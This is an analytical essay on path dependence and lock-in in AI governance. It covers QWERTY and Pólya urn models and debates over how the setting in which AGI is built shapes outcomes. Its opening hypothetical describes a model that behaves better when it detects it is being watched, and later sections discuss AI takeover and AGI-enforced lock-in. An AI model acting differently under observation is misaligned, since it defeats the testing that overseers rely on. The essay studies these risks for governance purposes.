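# Path dependence in AI governance and the choice between settings for developing AGI

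## The argument in outline

Path dependence is the tendency of early events in a process to change which outcomes are likely later, because each step makes further steps in the same direction easier. People who work on AI policy use the term to argue that the decisions governments and companies make about artificial intelligence are hard to undo. Many of them also think that the political and institutional setting in which developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects how well things turn out. AGI means an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. If both claims are right, people who want AGI to go well have reason to work on the setting as well as the technology, and to begin before the setting becomes hard to change.

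Suppose that developers could build the same AGI system, with the same design and abilities, by either of two routes. On the first route, three companies are a few months apart. Late in testing, engineers at the leading company notice that the system behaves better when it can tell that someone is watching. Finding out why might take half a year, and a rival will probably overtake the company in three months, so its managers have a strong reason to patch the visible symptom and release the system. On the second route, the states that host the large AI data centres have agreed on how fast their developers may proceed, and inspectors from each state visit the others' sites. The engineers make the same discovery, but they can pause for half a year without losing much ground, because their rivals face the same limits and everyone can check that they keep to them. Such a discovery is plausible.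 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated.

Both routes involve the same technology, but they differ in how many projects there are, who controls them, how rival states relate to each other, how fast the work goes and who can inspect it. Together these features make up the development environment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the view that the United States should hurry, counts an actor as racing if its main aim in AI development is to go faster so that it reaches AGI before others. On this definition, a company can move fast without racing, but it is racing once it sets its pace by its competitors' position rather than by the state of its own safety work.

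The example makes the agreement look better than it is. A single hidden data centre would put the signatories back in a race without their knowing it, and the governments that ran the scheme would have great power over who gets to use AGI.

### AGI, AI governance and AI takeover

Experts disagree about how to define and measure AGI, and about whether anyone can build it. Those who expect it soon start from the fact that large companies are trying to build it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aim to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks, and thought that systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. The computation used to train leading models was also growing quickly, by a factor of about four each year according to an estimate that Bommasani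 and colleagues gave in 2025. In 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by the end of 2027 and 50 percent by the end of 2029, with a 50 percent chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of 2030. These are one forecaster's judgements, and they are at the short end of the range. If they are roughly right, though, most of the governments and companies that will shape the outcome are already in place.

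AI governance, in a broad sense, is the work of deciding how societies should direct the development and use of AI. In a September 2017 forum post, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shared an analogy from a draft by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Dafoe compared the field to building a city. Someone has to study the materials, such as the price and strength of steel, and someone has to understand what the developers, residents and businesses each want. Governance in Dafoe's narrower sense is the search for the infrastructure, laws and norms that would make the best city, and policy is drafting particular measures. Choosing a development environment for AGI belongs mostly to this narrower kind of governance, although it has no hope of succeeding without an understanding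 of what each group wants.

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human goals gain control that humans cannot take back. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard this as the default result of building superintelligence in the near term, and think that human extinction would probably follow. The term "loss of control" often has a wider meaning. Bommasani and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, apply it to any model that operates harmfully without the direct control of a human overseer. An unsupervised program that wipes a hospital's database would count, though it falls far short of a takeover. They place loss of control among the risks for which evidence is unclear but growing.

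A good outcome also requires avoiding catastrophes other than a takeover. Barnett and Scher list misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and lasting authoritarian rule. A setting that guards well against one of these can protect poorly against another.

### Two opposite uses of one term

The idea that early choices about a technology matter more than late ones is much older than the current debate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the American hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, cites a 1980 remark by Langdon Winner to justify its attention to such early discussions. Winner held that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology first appears, and that they lose this freedom once equipment, investment and habit have formed around the first commitments.

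Some people conclude that governments should act early, while they can still set good precedents. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, warn that early design and governance choices "can create enduring path dependencies", and recommend that policymakers assess risks in advance and build safety into the first designs. Their example is the internet, where early technical decisions persisted even as risks emerged. This example shows poor choices lasting, so the claim that good choices would last equally well is an inference, though a reasonable one.

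Others fear that bad rules will be hard to undo, so they would hold off on regulating. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency". His example was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can obtain and run. Rules that harmed open models might remove a check on the power of a few enormous companies, but such models might also turn out to be terrible, and Ball thought it was too early to know. He does expect AI to become very powerful, and put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 percent.

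Both uses already appear in the discussion of Flynn's 2017 post, which is now marked "No longer endorsed". Flynn gave path dependence as a reason to wait. He observed that it is difficult to pass a law that is the opposite of one you have just lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He would make only a few recommendations to governments right away (fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, avoid arms races) and leave most other questions until the strategic picture was clear.

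A commenter with the username klevanoff accepted that ill-conceived early actions make later correction harder, but argued that if outcomes depend on early steps, inaction by careful people can do more damage than their mistakes, because others who care less about rigour will take those steps instead. Klevanoff added that the policy process is also path-dependent, since advisers who gain standing early tend to have more influence later, and that reversible mistakes do less harm and are easier to learn from early on. Klevanoff did not call for immediate action but suggested that someone should study path dependence in policymaking, since nobody can be sure beforehand which actions are reversible.

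The disagreement continues. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for building up governments' capacity to govern AI, describes the same dilemma: governments may lock in poorly designed rules if they act too early, or lose the chance to act if they wait too long. Charlotte Stix's *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argues more cautiously that new institutions are difficult to change once they exist, and that their composition will constrain or catalyse later governance. This is a reason to take as much care in deciding not to create institutions as in designing them.

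The further idea that one might choose a development environment seems to have no single founding text. Parts of it appear in passing. In an endnote, Flynn tentatively suggested that governments fund joint research projects in neutral countries, with open membership. Miles Brundage, who had read a draft, replied that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection. Both proposals concerned who should build advanced AI and who should be able to inspect the project. Systematic comparisons of whole environments came years later.

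### The five premises

Put together, the argument has five premises.

1. Early decisions shift which development environment arises, and they become costly to reverse.
2. Development environments differ in their odds of a good outcome.
3. More than one environment is still reachable.
4. Identifiable actors can influence which one arises.
5. Those actors can tell well enough in advance which direction is better.

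The conclusion is that early effort to change the environment is worthwhile.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are factual claims, but nobody can simply look them up. The record of past laws, institutions and technical standards bears on premise 1. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the phrase "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave durable traces in later models. The phrase describes the premise but does not prove it. Premise 3 concerns the present state of politics and industry. Premise 4 requires a list of people and bodies with real power over the outcome, and the argument needs some of them to be willing to use it. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, illustrates the work involved by covering the powers each key actor holds and how others might influence that actor.

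Premise 2 combines a question of fact with a judgement of value. Whether a race makes AI takeover more likely than an agreement does is a question of fact, but nobody has built AGI under both conditions and compared the results, so the answers rest on models, analogies and expert judgement. In their own assessment, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high where companies develop it under light regulation, and as low where states build the means to stop dangerous development and eventually use them. The word "good" introduces the judgement of value, since people weigh the dangers of takeover, war and tyranny differently.

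*The Polarity Problem* uses a thought experiment that isolates what premise 2 requires. It supposes that every new AGI has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity, and asks whether it is safer for a single AGI to defeat all the others or for several to survive. With one AGI, the chance of an aligned one is ten percent. With ten, if their chances are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, while the chance that all ten are aligned is one in ten billion. The odds change with the number of actors even though the technology is the same. Whether ten AGIs are safer than one depends on whether one aligned AGI can protect humanity from the rest, or one misaligned AGI is enough to ruin everything.

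Premise 5 is a judgement about how much the actors know, and it is a stronger claim than it looks. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compared three broad strategies and found that the best one depends on how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives. Cooperation between states did best with long timelines and easier alignment. A bid for national advantage became more viable with shorter timelines or moderate difficulty, particularly where cooperation looked unlikely, but it carried the most inherent risk. A global moratorium might be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it was the least viable of the three. Someone who does not know how hard alignment is may still have grounds for a choice, for instance if one option does tolerably well in every case, but that would need a separate argument.

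A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *d* be the amount by which an effort raises the probability of one environment over another, and *s* the share of that shift that survives until developers build AGI. Let *g* be the difference between the two environments in the probability of a good outcome, and *c* the probability that the actors are pushing in the right direction. If they are right, they gain *s* × *d* × *g*. If they are wrong, they lose the same amount. The expected gain is therefore

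*s* × *d* × *g* × (2*c* − 1).

Premise 1 is about *s*, premise 2 about *g*, premises 3 and 4 about *d*, and premise 5 about *c*. In an invented example, an effort shifts the probability by one percentage point, half of that shift lasts, the environments differ by twenty points, and the people making the effort are 70 percent sure of the direction. The chance of a good outcome then rises by 0.04 percentage points. This is a small increase, but many people would consider it a large return on the work of a few dozen researchers if the stakes include human extinction. The gain is zero if *c* is one half, whatever the other terms are, and negative if *c* is lower, in which case greater persistence increases the harm.

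Ball and Bommasani and colleagues both believe that early rules last, so they agree that *s* is high. They draw different lessons from this because they disagree about *c*, at least for the more ambitious measures. Path dependence alone doesn't favor acting or waiting, because it multiplies the effects of whatever one does.

Strong evidence for premise 1 can also count against premise 3, because the more strongly early decisions constrain later ones, the more likely it is that decisions made in the past decade have already ruled out some environments. The argument works best when path dependence is moderate, with decisions lasting long enough to matter and the important ones still to come.

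Calling the effort "worthwhile" is also a modest claim. The expected gain has to justify the people and money it takes, which could instead go into making AI systems themselves safer. Someone could accept all five premises and still decide to spend the next year on alignment research.

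## What path dependence and lock-in mean

Premise 1 is that early decisions affect which development environment arises and become hard to reverse. Economists described this pattern in markets before political scientists looked for it in laws and institutions. The layout of the typewriter keyboard made the pattern famous. The economic historian Paul David told its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), where he called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including accidents, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

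### From typewriters to politics

In 1867 Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine whose typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed if the typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production in 1873, finished the layout. Few people bought the machine, and David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon sold machines without typebars, some with a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

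David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Meanwhile, building a machine with any layout had become cheap, so manufacturers used the layout typists already knew. In David's view, the industry had settled too early on the wrong system, although nobody had planned it and everyone was free to choose.

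W. Brian Arthur, who developed the theory at the same time, took a more mathematical approach. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* on EH.net, he started from an analogy with positive feedback in the natural sciences. His central concept is increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive the more it has been adopted. As the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* recounts, Alfred Marshall had speculated in 1890 that where several firms all enjoyed increasing returns, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) found that such markets can reach an inefficient result even if everyone chooses rationally, that ordinary policy measures cannot always change the result afterwards, and that knowing supply and demand is not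 enough to predict it. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that rational expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

Political scientists took up the term, often without defining it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) distinguishes two senses. In the broad sense, earlier stages of a sequence affect later ones. In the narrow sense, which Pierson adopted and Premise 1 depends on, each step along a path makes further steps along it more likely, because the relative benefits of staying on it grow. Pierson quoted Margaret Levi, who held that path dependence has to mean that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high".

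### Five ways in which a choice reinforces itself

Pierson took four mechanisms from Arthur's work on technology and argued that they operate at least as strongly in politics. One is high set-up costs. Suppose a government founds an inspectorate for large AI data centres. It needs secure laboratories, a legal mandate and engineers who could earn more elsewhere, which together cost 100 million dollars before the first inspection. Each inspection then costs 1 million. When the legislature later wants someone to test models for dangerous cyber abilities, it will probably give the job to the inspectorate, even if a separate body would do it better, because setting up that body would cost another 100 million.

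Learning increases an established option's advantage over its rivals. Inspectors who have used a test for five years know where it fails, and the companies have staff who know how to prepare for it. A rival test might be better in principle, but nobody yet knows how to run it, so it compares worse with the old test than it would have in the old test's first year.

Coordination matters once other countries also require reports from AI companies. A second country gains by copying the first country's definitions and forms, because companies can then comply with both countries' rules at once. A tenth country gains more than the second did. By then, a country that prefers different definitions has to persuade nine others to change or accept the disadvantages of using its own.

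Expectations can have the same effect before anyone has adopted anything. If officials in two rival states expect a race to AGI, they will fund national projects and relax rules in preparation, which gives each side more reason to expect a race. *Why do we need social singularity?* explains this kind of loop with Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail, even if it is solvent. Expectations can also make regulation more likely. Companies that expect a licensing law in three years may start building what it would require, and then have less reason to oppose it.

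The last mechanism, the use of power to protect that power, belongs more to politics than to markets. Pierson points out that political authority can magnify an existing imbalance of power, since those who win a political contest may write the rules for the next one. A company that leads when a government first drafts AI licensing rules can lobby for requirements that it already meets and that newcomers cannot afford. It can then spend the protected profits on more lobbying. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes such an alliance, the "tech-industrial complex" of large technology firms, their financiers, research organisations and defence agencies, which the current American administration regards as critical to its lead in AI. The government will be less willing to restrain these firms as it comes to depend on them more.

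Pierson gives several reasons why politics is also harder to correct than markets. Bad laws face less competition than bad products. It is often unclear which policy caused which result, so people learn slowly from mistakes. Politicians have short time horizons, and many constitutions are designed to make change difficult. He draws on the economic historian Douglass North, who argued that people adapt to whatever their institutions reward. If institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. By the same reasoning, companies would lose more from a slower environment after they have hired, borrowed and built for speed than before.

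### Inertia, sunk costs and irreversible acts

Arrangements can also last for reasons other than increasing returns, the simplest being inertia. A voluntary AI guideline may stay on a ministry's website for ten years because nobody bothers to withdraw it. But a new minister could easily withdraw it, and doing so would be no harder in the tenth year than in the first. A path-dependent arrangement, by contrast, becomes harder to leave over time.

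A sunk cost is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered. The 100 million dollars spent on the inspectorate's laboratories is no reason to keep them if they cannot test the newest models, although officials may treat it as one. Set-up costs matter because they affect how much each option will cost from now on. If the old laboratories can test the next model for 1 million dollars, and a better design would first need another 100 million, keeping the old ones can be sensible even for someone who ignores what has already been spent.

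Some acts are immediately irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot retract them. This takes one decision rather than a series of reinforcing steps. Path-dependent outcomes, by contrast, can often be reversed, though with difficulty. Levi compared them to the branches of a tree. A climber can move from one branch to another, and must if her branch dies, but she usually follows the one she started on.

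Saying only that history matters is a weaker claim than any of these. Pierson takes from Andrew Abbott the example of a group that organises 40 percent of its potential members. The figure means something different if the group used to organise all of them than if it used to organise a tenth, but nothing in the example pushes membership further in either direction. History also matters when an early event provokes a reaction against itself. A clumsy AI law, for example, could discredit regulation for a decade and make similar laws less likely.

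A critical juncture is a short period in which several outcomes are open and choices have unusually lasting effects. In Pierson's account, such periods punctuate political development, and the mechanisms above reinforce whatever emerged from them. In David's story, the juncture came around 1890, when touch typing existed but few people had learned it. The people who settled on a keyboard were mostly typists, teachers and office managers, and probably few of them thought they were choosing one for the next century. People usually recognise a critical juncture afterwards, so anyone who says AI governance is at one now is claiming to recognise it unusually early.

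### The urn model

David, Arthur and Pierson illustrate increasing returns with a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice that of three heads from a fair coin. When the urn holds 100 balls, every split from 1 red and 99 blue to 99 red and 1 blue is equally likely. The share of red settles down in each run because each new ball changes it less, but one run may settle at 12 percent red and another at 71 percent.

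In this urn, each colour grows on average in proportion to its number, so the expected final share of red always equals its present share. Adding one extra red ball at the start, when there is one ball of each colour, raises that expected share from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding it when the urn holds 50 balls of each colour raises the share only to 51/101, or about 50.5 percent. The early ball therefore increases the expected share by roughly 34 times as much as the late one, though blue still ends up with the majority in a quarter of all runs.

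The colour shares in a Pólya urn can settle at any level, though the urn is sometimes taken to show that one option eventually crowds out the rest. One colour takes over only if the chance of drawing a colour rises more than in proportion to its number of balls. David relied on a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues about a more general urn with unbounded increasing returns, in which one colour's share approaches 100 percent with certainty. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number, an urn with 60 red balls and 40 blue gives red a chance of 3,600/5,200, or about 69 percent. The red share therefore tends to rise, and the chance of drawing red rises with it.

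A process can also counteract earlier outcomes instead of reinforcing them. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) describes a "balancing process" in which each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour. The urn ends up half red and half blue however it starts. If it starts with one extra red ball, the expected share of red is only about 0.01 percentage points above 50% by the time the urn holds 100 balls.

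| Rule for adding balls | Expected final red share from 2 red, 1 blue | Expected final red share from 51 red, 50 blue |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour, chance proportional to number | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| Same colour, chance proportional to number squared | about 88% | about 57% |
| Opposite colour | 50% | 50% |

In the formula for the value of early effort, *s* is the share of an initial shift that survives until developers build AGI. In the Pólya urn, *s* is one. In the urn with squares, it is greater than two for the early ball because the process amplifies the first shift. In the balancing urn, it falls towards zero. The value of *s* for AI governance therefore depends on which urn AI politics resembles. Page suggests that politics may balance where two camps oppose each other, since a victory for those who prefer markets can rouse those who prefer bureaucracy. *Why do we need social singularity?*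 similarly criticises scenarios in which humanity slowly loses control to AI for including the feedback that makes matters worse but omitting the opposition this would provoke. If each relaxation of AI rules leads more people to demand rules, early victories for either side will fade.

Page also shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to affect the final outcome. They are not sufficient because two options can both reinforce themselves, but if one does so much more strongly, it wins whatever happens first. This could be a problem for premise 1, because if commercial and military rewards strengthen racing far more than trust strengthens agreements, racing might win from nearly any starting point. Increasing returns are not necessary because constraints can also make the outcome depend on history. In the United States, wage controls during the Second World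 War stopped firms from competing for workers with higher pay but allowed them to offer health benefits, and employer-provided health care grew from there. A legislature with time for only one AI bill in a session faces a small constraint of this kind, because whichever bill passes displaces the others.

Page's next correction concerns the order of events, which doesn't matter in the Pólya urn. Drawing three reds and then a blue has the same probability, 1/20, as drawing a blue and then three reds, and after either sequence one only has to count the balls to predict what comes next. Page doubts that real history is so simple, and observes that someone who read George Washington's biography with its pages shuffled would hardly understand why he freed his slaves. Order could well matter in AI governance. A country that trains expert inspectors and then writes a licensing law may write a different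 law from one that writes the law first, even though both end up with inspectors and a licence.

### The dispute over QWERTY

David's article made QWERTY the standard example of an inferior technology that won by accident, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis spent years contesting that story. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) reviews the dispute, which is about both whether the story is accurate and whether it is relevant.

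The evidence that QWERTY is inferior is thin even as David presents it. He mentions that devotees of the Dvorak keyboard held most of the speed-typing records, that Apple's advertising promised typing 20 to 40 percent faster, and that US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retraining recovered its cost within ten days of full-time work. The first two come from enthusiasts and a seller. Only the Navy's result is the kind of evidence that might settle the matter, and it comes from a single set of experiments. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), a discussion paper from the University of Strathclyde, found that the layout was about the best its designers could have done in 1873 with the resources they had. But the problem it solved was temporary, so the layout could still have been a poor choice by 1900.

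Laboratory evidence also favours the critics. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes experimental markets that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran in 2009 to see how often people stick with an inferior product. They found no cases, and concluded that the QWERTY effect is interesting in theory but poses little threat to real markets.

The more general objection is that costly errors which people could have foreseen and avoided are rare. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular statement of Liebowitz and Margolis's case, accepts that the past influences the future, since some things are durable, but rejects the "juicy version" in which markets trap people in choices that are no longer appropriate. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it is pointless to call an outcome inefficient if the mistake was unavoidable given what people knew. If it was avoidable, someone could have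 profited by avoiding it. Patents, property rights and capital markets allow investors to back a technology that pays off late, so the better option will usually find a sponsor. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw accordingly defines lock-in narrowly, requiring that a better alternative exists, that people know about it, and that the costs of switching are not high.

Lock-in is possible under this definition even when people know of something better and can switch easily, because they may be unable to switch together. If ten countries use one reporting standard and would all prefer another, any country that moves alone loses compatibility with the other nine. The notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes this situation using game theory. Staying put can be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by moving alone, and still be Pareto-inefficient, meaning that some could gain without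 anyone losing.

Pierson replies that the benefits of increasing returns often go to people other than the investor, as when a cluster of firms attracts skilled workers that every firm nearby can hire. In such cases, no investor can capture the whole gain from choosing well. This is even clearer for institutions, since nobody can patent a legislature or profit from investing in a treaty. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on far-sighted markets, but those markets depend on institutions that someone had to create. Pierson also holds that unavoidable mistakes still matter for explaining why societies took the course they did.

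His last reply is enough for a historian but does not help someone who wants to change AI policy. Pierson accepts Oliver Williamson's point that policymakers may gain little from knowing that path dependence exists if they cannot identify the better path in advance. For the same reason, the economist Paul Krugman doubts that governments can often pick the right industries to support, although he does not think path dependence is rare.

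Both sides agree that QWERTY lasted, which is the most important fact about it for premise 1. They disagree about whether it was a mistake and whether anyone could have known. Premise 1 does not depend on either answer, and Pierson gives good reasons to expect early choices about institutions to last as well. The critics' arguments are a stronger objection to premise 5, the claim that actors can tell in advance which direction is better. Arthur's own theory supports the critics on this point, because the early sensitivity that lets a small push change the outcome also makes the outcome hard to predict.

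### Lock-in

In economics, lock-in usually means being stuck with something worse than an available alternative. Writers on the long-term future use the word differently. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability. The definition covers both good and bad outcomes, so it would include human extinction as well as a lasting guarantee of human rights.

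The definition from Finnveden and colleagues also avoids the question of whether anyone could still change the outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues found this hard to apply because it depends on whose abilities one counts. For example, a dictator with complete power could abolish his regime tomorrow. If it is nearly certain that he never will, the regime is locked in on their definition, though it may not be on Ord's. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and remains open to argument.

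They worry most about global value lock-in. It happens when many different values might still prevail among powerful actors before some date, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. Their main claim is that AGI would make such lock-in technically feasible for a wide variety of values, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

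The first of the argument's three steps concerns storage. A constitution cannot record what its drafters would have thought about a technology they never imagined, but an AGI trained on their views could answer new questions, and engineers could preserve that AGI exactly. They could correct small errors by comparing several copies. If each of three copies has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given place, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03 percent, and adding copies reduces it quickly.

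The second step is loyalty. Human officials have desires of their own, and they die. AGI systems could do the same work if someone has solved the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. These systems might drift as they learned, so the institution could start a fresh copy of the original whenever a difficult question arose and ask it to judge. Finnveden and colleagues consider this the least certain step. The third step is defence. An institution that already dominated the world militarily and economically could watch for rivals with little effort and store copies of itself in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or another civilisation could remove it.

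These claims are about whether such an institution could be built. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to build one, and it allows that almost nobody might want an institution that its founders could not later change.

### Persistent path-dependence

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the bolder claim that something of this kind is fairly likely to happen soon. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he adopts the definition from *AGI and Lock-in* but treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. An effect has "persistent path-dependence" if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and should change how valuable we expect even the very distant future to be.

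Several of his mechanisms give people more control over the future. The first is the AGI-enforced institution. Someone aligns an AGI with a constitution, gives it the power to enforce that constitution, stores copies in several places, and reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. This could work within one country, and two countries could bind themselves with a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems complied with the treaty.

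Entrenched power ordinarily ends when rulers die, and immortality removes that limit. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely, and then to staff the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Values could also pass unchanged from one generation to the next if people chose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children. A regime whose citizens were designed to approve of it would need no secret police. Even without a dictator, designing successors could do harm by fixing ordinary moral opinion as it stood when people first became able to pass it on exactly. Strong self-modification would let living people fix their own values too, so a zealot could choose to make his faith immune to any evidence.

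Other developments would remove the shocks that upset plans in the past. The most important is global hegemony, in which one country, company or alliance dominates the world and has no outside competitors. MacAskill thinks that the people likely to become world dictators would be worse than average, and that a dictator would be less likely to reflect carefully on their values. Even without a hegemon, the balance of power could stop changing if defence became much easier than attack. Technological progress might also end because nothing important was left to discover.

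None of these technologies has to exist when lock-in begins. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This makes his argument relevant to present politics, because whoever holds power when AGI arrives could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one.

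MacAskill's overall estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future can only be good or bad, and each is equally likely today. A one-third fall in variance then corresponds to learning enough by 2100 to put the odds at about 79 to 21, one way or the other. That would be a large change for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain. MacAskill offers the figure as a judgement and does not derive it. It also depends on AGI arriving soon and setting off explosive technological growth. In a summary of the essay, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance that an "intelligence explosion" starts within ten years at over one in three.

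### Whether effects wash out

MacAskill wrote the essay to answer the objection that the effects of what we do now "wash out" over long enough periods. On this view, no attempt to improve the future will have a lasting effect, except preventing human extinction.

Page makes the objection precise with the Ergodic Theorem. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from each state to every other, then its long-run distribution across those states is the same wherever it began. Suppose that each year a country with strict AI rules has a 10 percent chance of switching to permissive ones, and a country with permissive rules has a 10 percent chance of switching to strict ones. If two countries start on opposite sides, the difference between their chances of having strict rules falls from 100 percentage points to 33 after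 five years, 11 after ten, and about a thousandth of a point after fifty.

Making only one state permanent would not make the starting point matter forever. If strict rules were permanent and permissive ones were not, every country would end up strict, whichever it began with. With a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, the starting point matters forever only if the process can end in at least two different places and cannot get from one to the other. MacAskill's mechanisms amount to a claim that AGI will change the probabilities so that some states become impossible to leave, and that several different end states are possible. Those conditions would be enough for the starting point to have a permanent effect. He compares the process to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot.

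He also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation on Earth. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our region of space, so the region would stay empty in only about a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction therefore mostly changes who occupies the future, and someone who wants to prevent it for the sake of the long term has to believe that a human civilisation would be better than its replacements. The same holds for AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone willing to make such comparisons has no obvious reason to refuse others, such as whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. This is a good reply to people who hold the combination of views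 that MacAskill describes, but it fails against anyone who thinks that all such comparisons are guesswork.

The case for working on the development environment needs much less than this, because Premise 1 only requires a decision to last until developers build AGI. In the example of the two countries, a third of the initial difference remains after five years. That would matter a great deal if AGI arrived then, even though nothing would remain after fifty. If MacAskill's thesis is right, the stakes are higher, because the arrangements in force when AGI arrives could last longer than any before them.

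The economist Robin Hanson had criticised an earlier version of these ideas, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, in his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He objected that immortality produces neither stable values nor world domination. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values change. Software does not die either, but it "consistently rots". Bacteria, which biologists until recently thought immortal, compete all the time. Hanson thought MacAskill had identified only one scenario that could produce a permanent takeover, in which a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson doubts that this will happen.

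The 2025 essay answers part of this criticism. Reloading an original AGI is a specific remedy for drift, and no nation has had anything like it. Treaties and strong defences would allow lock-in without a single winner. But the essay relies on very rapid progress to bring the technologies together within years or decades, and it says little about what happens if several immortal institutions with conflicting values compete. One reader of the summary suggested that natural selection would then take over. *AGI and Lock-in* cites some evidence that supports Hanson on ageing. An analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if nobody aged, so death seems to be a smaller obstacle to lasting rule than the Stalin example suggests.

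Hanson's other criticism is closer to practical policy. MacAskill's book favoured a long period of reflection, with limits on competition, before humanity does anything permanent. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to enforce this would itself risk causing lock-in, and guessed that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. The 2025 essay does treat concentrated power as a danger, but anyone who wants a body strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in still has to explain what would stop it from locking in its own preferences.

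In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) raised different doubts. MacAskill had compared present society to molten glass that can still take many shapes, and Schliesser objected that he offered no measure of how malleable society is. The book also undermined the comparison by describing a single, increasingly uniform global culture. The criticism applies equally to premise 3, because the claim that several development environments are still reachable also needs evidence. Schliesser also thought that MacAskill treated technology as the cause of lock-in and neglected the institutions that keep values diverse. Writing, for example, made ideas last but also greatly increased the number in circulation.

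Schliesser found one step in the argument close to utopian. The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in*, whose argument was already circulating in 2022, assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution. He did not see why rival powers would do so under the stress of a changing climate. It is fair to doubt that such an agreement is likely, but the paper uses it to show that stability is possible, and suggests that much less might be enough in practice. MacAskill's later essay adds that one country could lock in its own arrangements first and become dominant afterwards.

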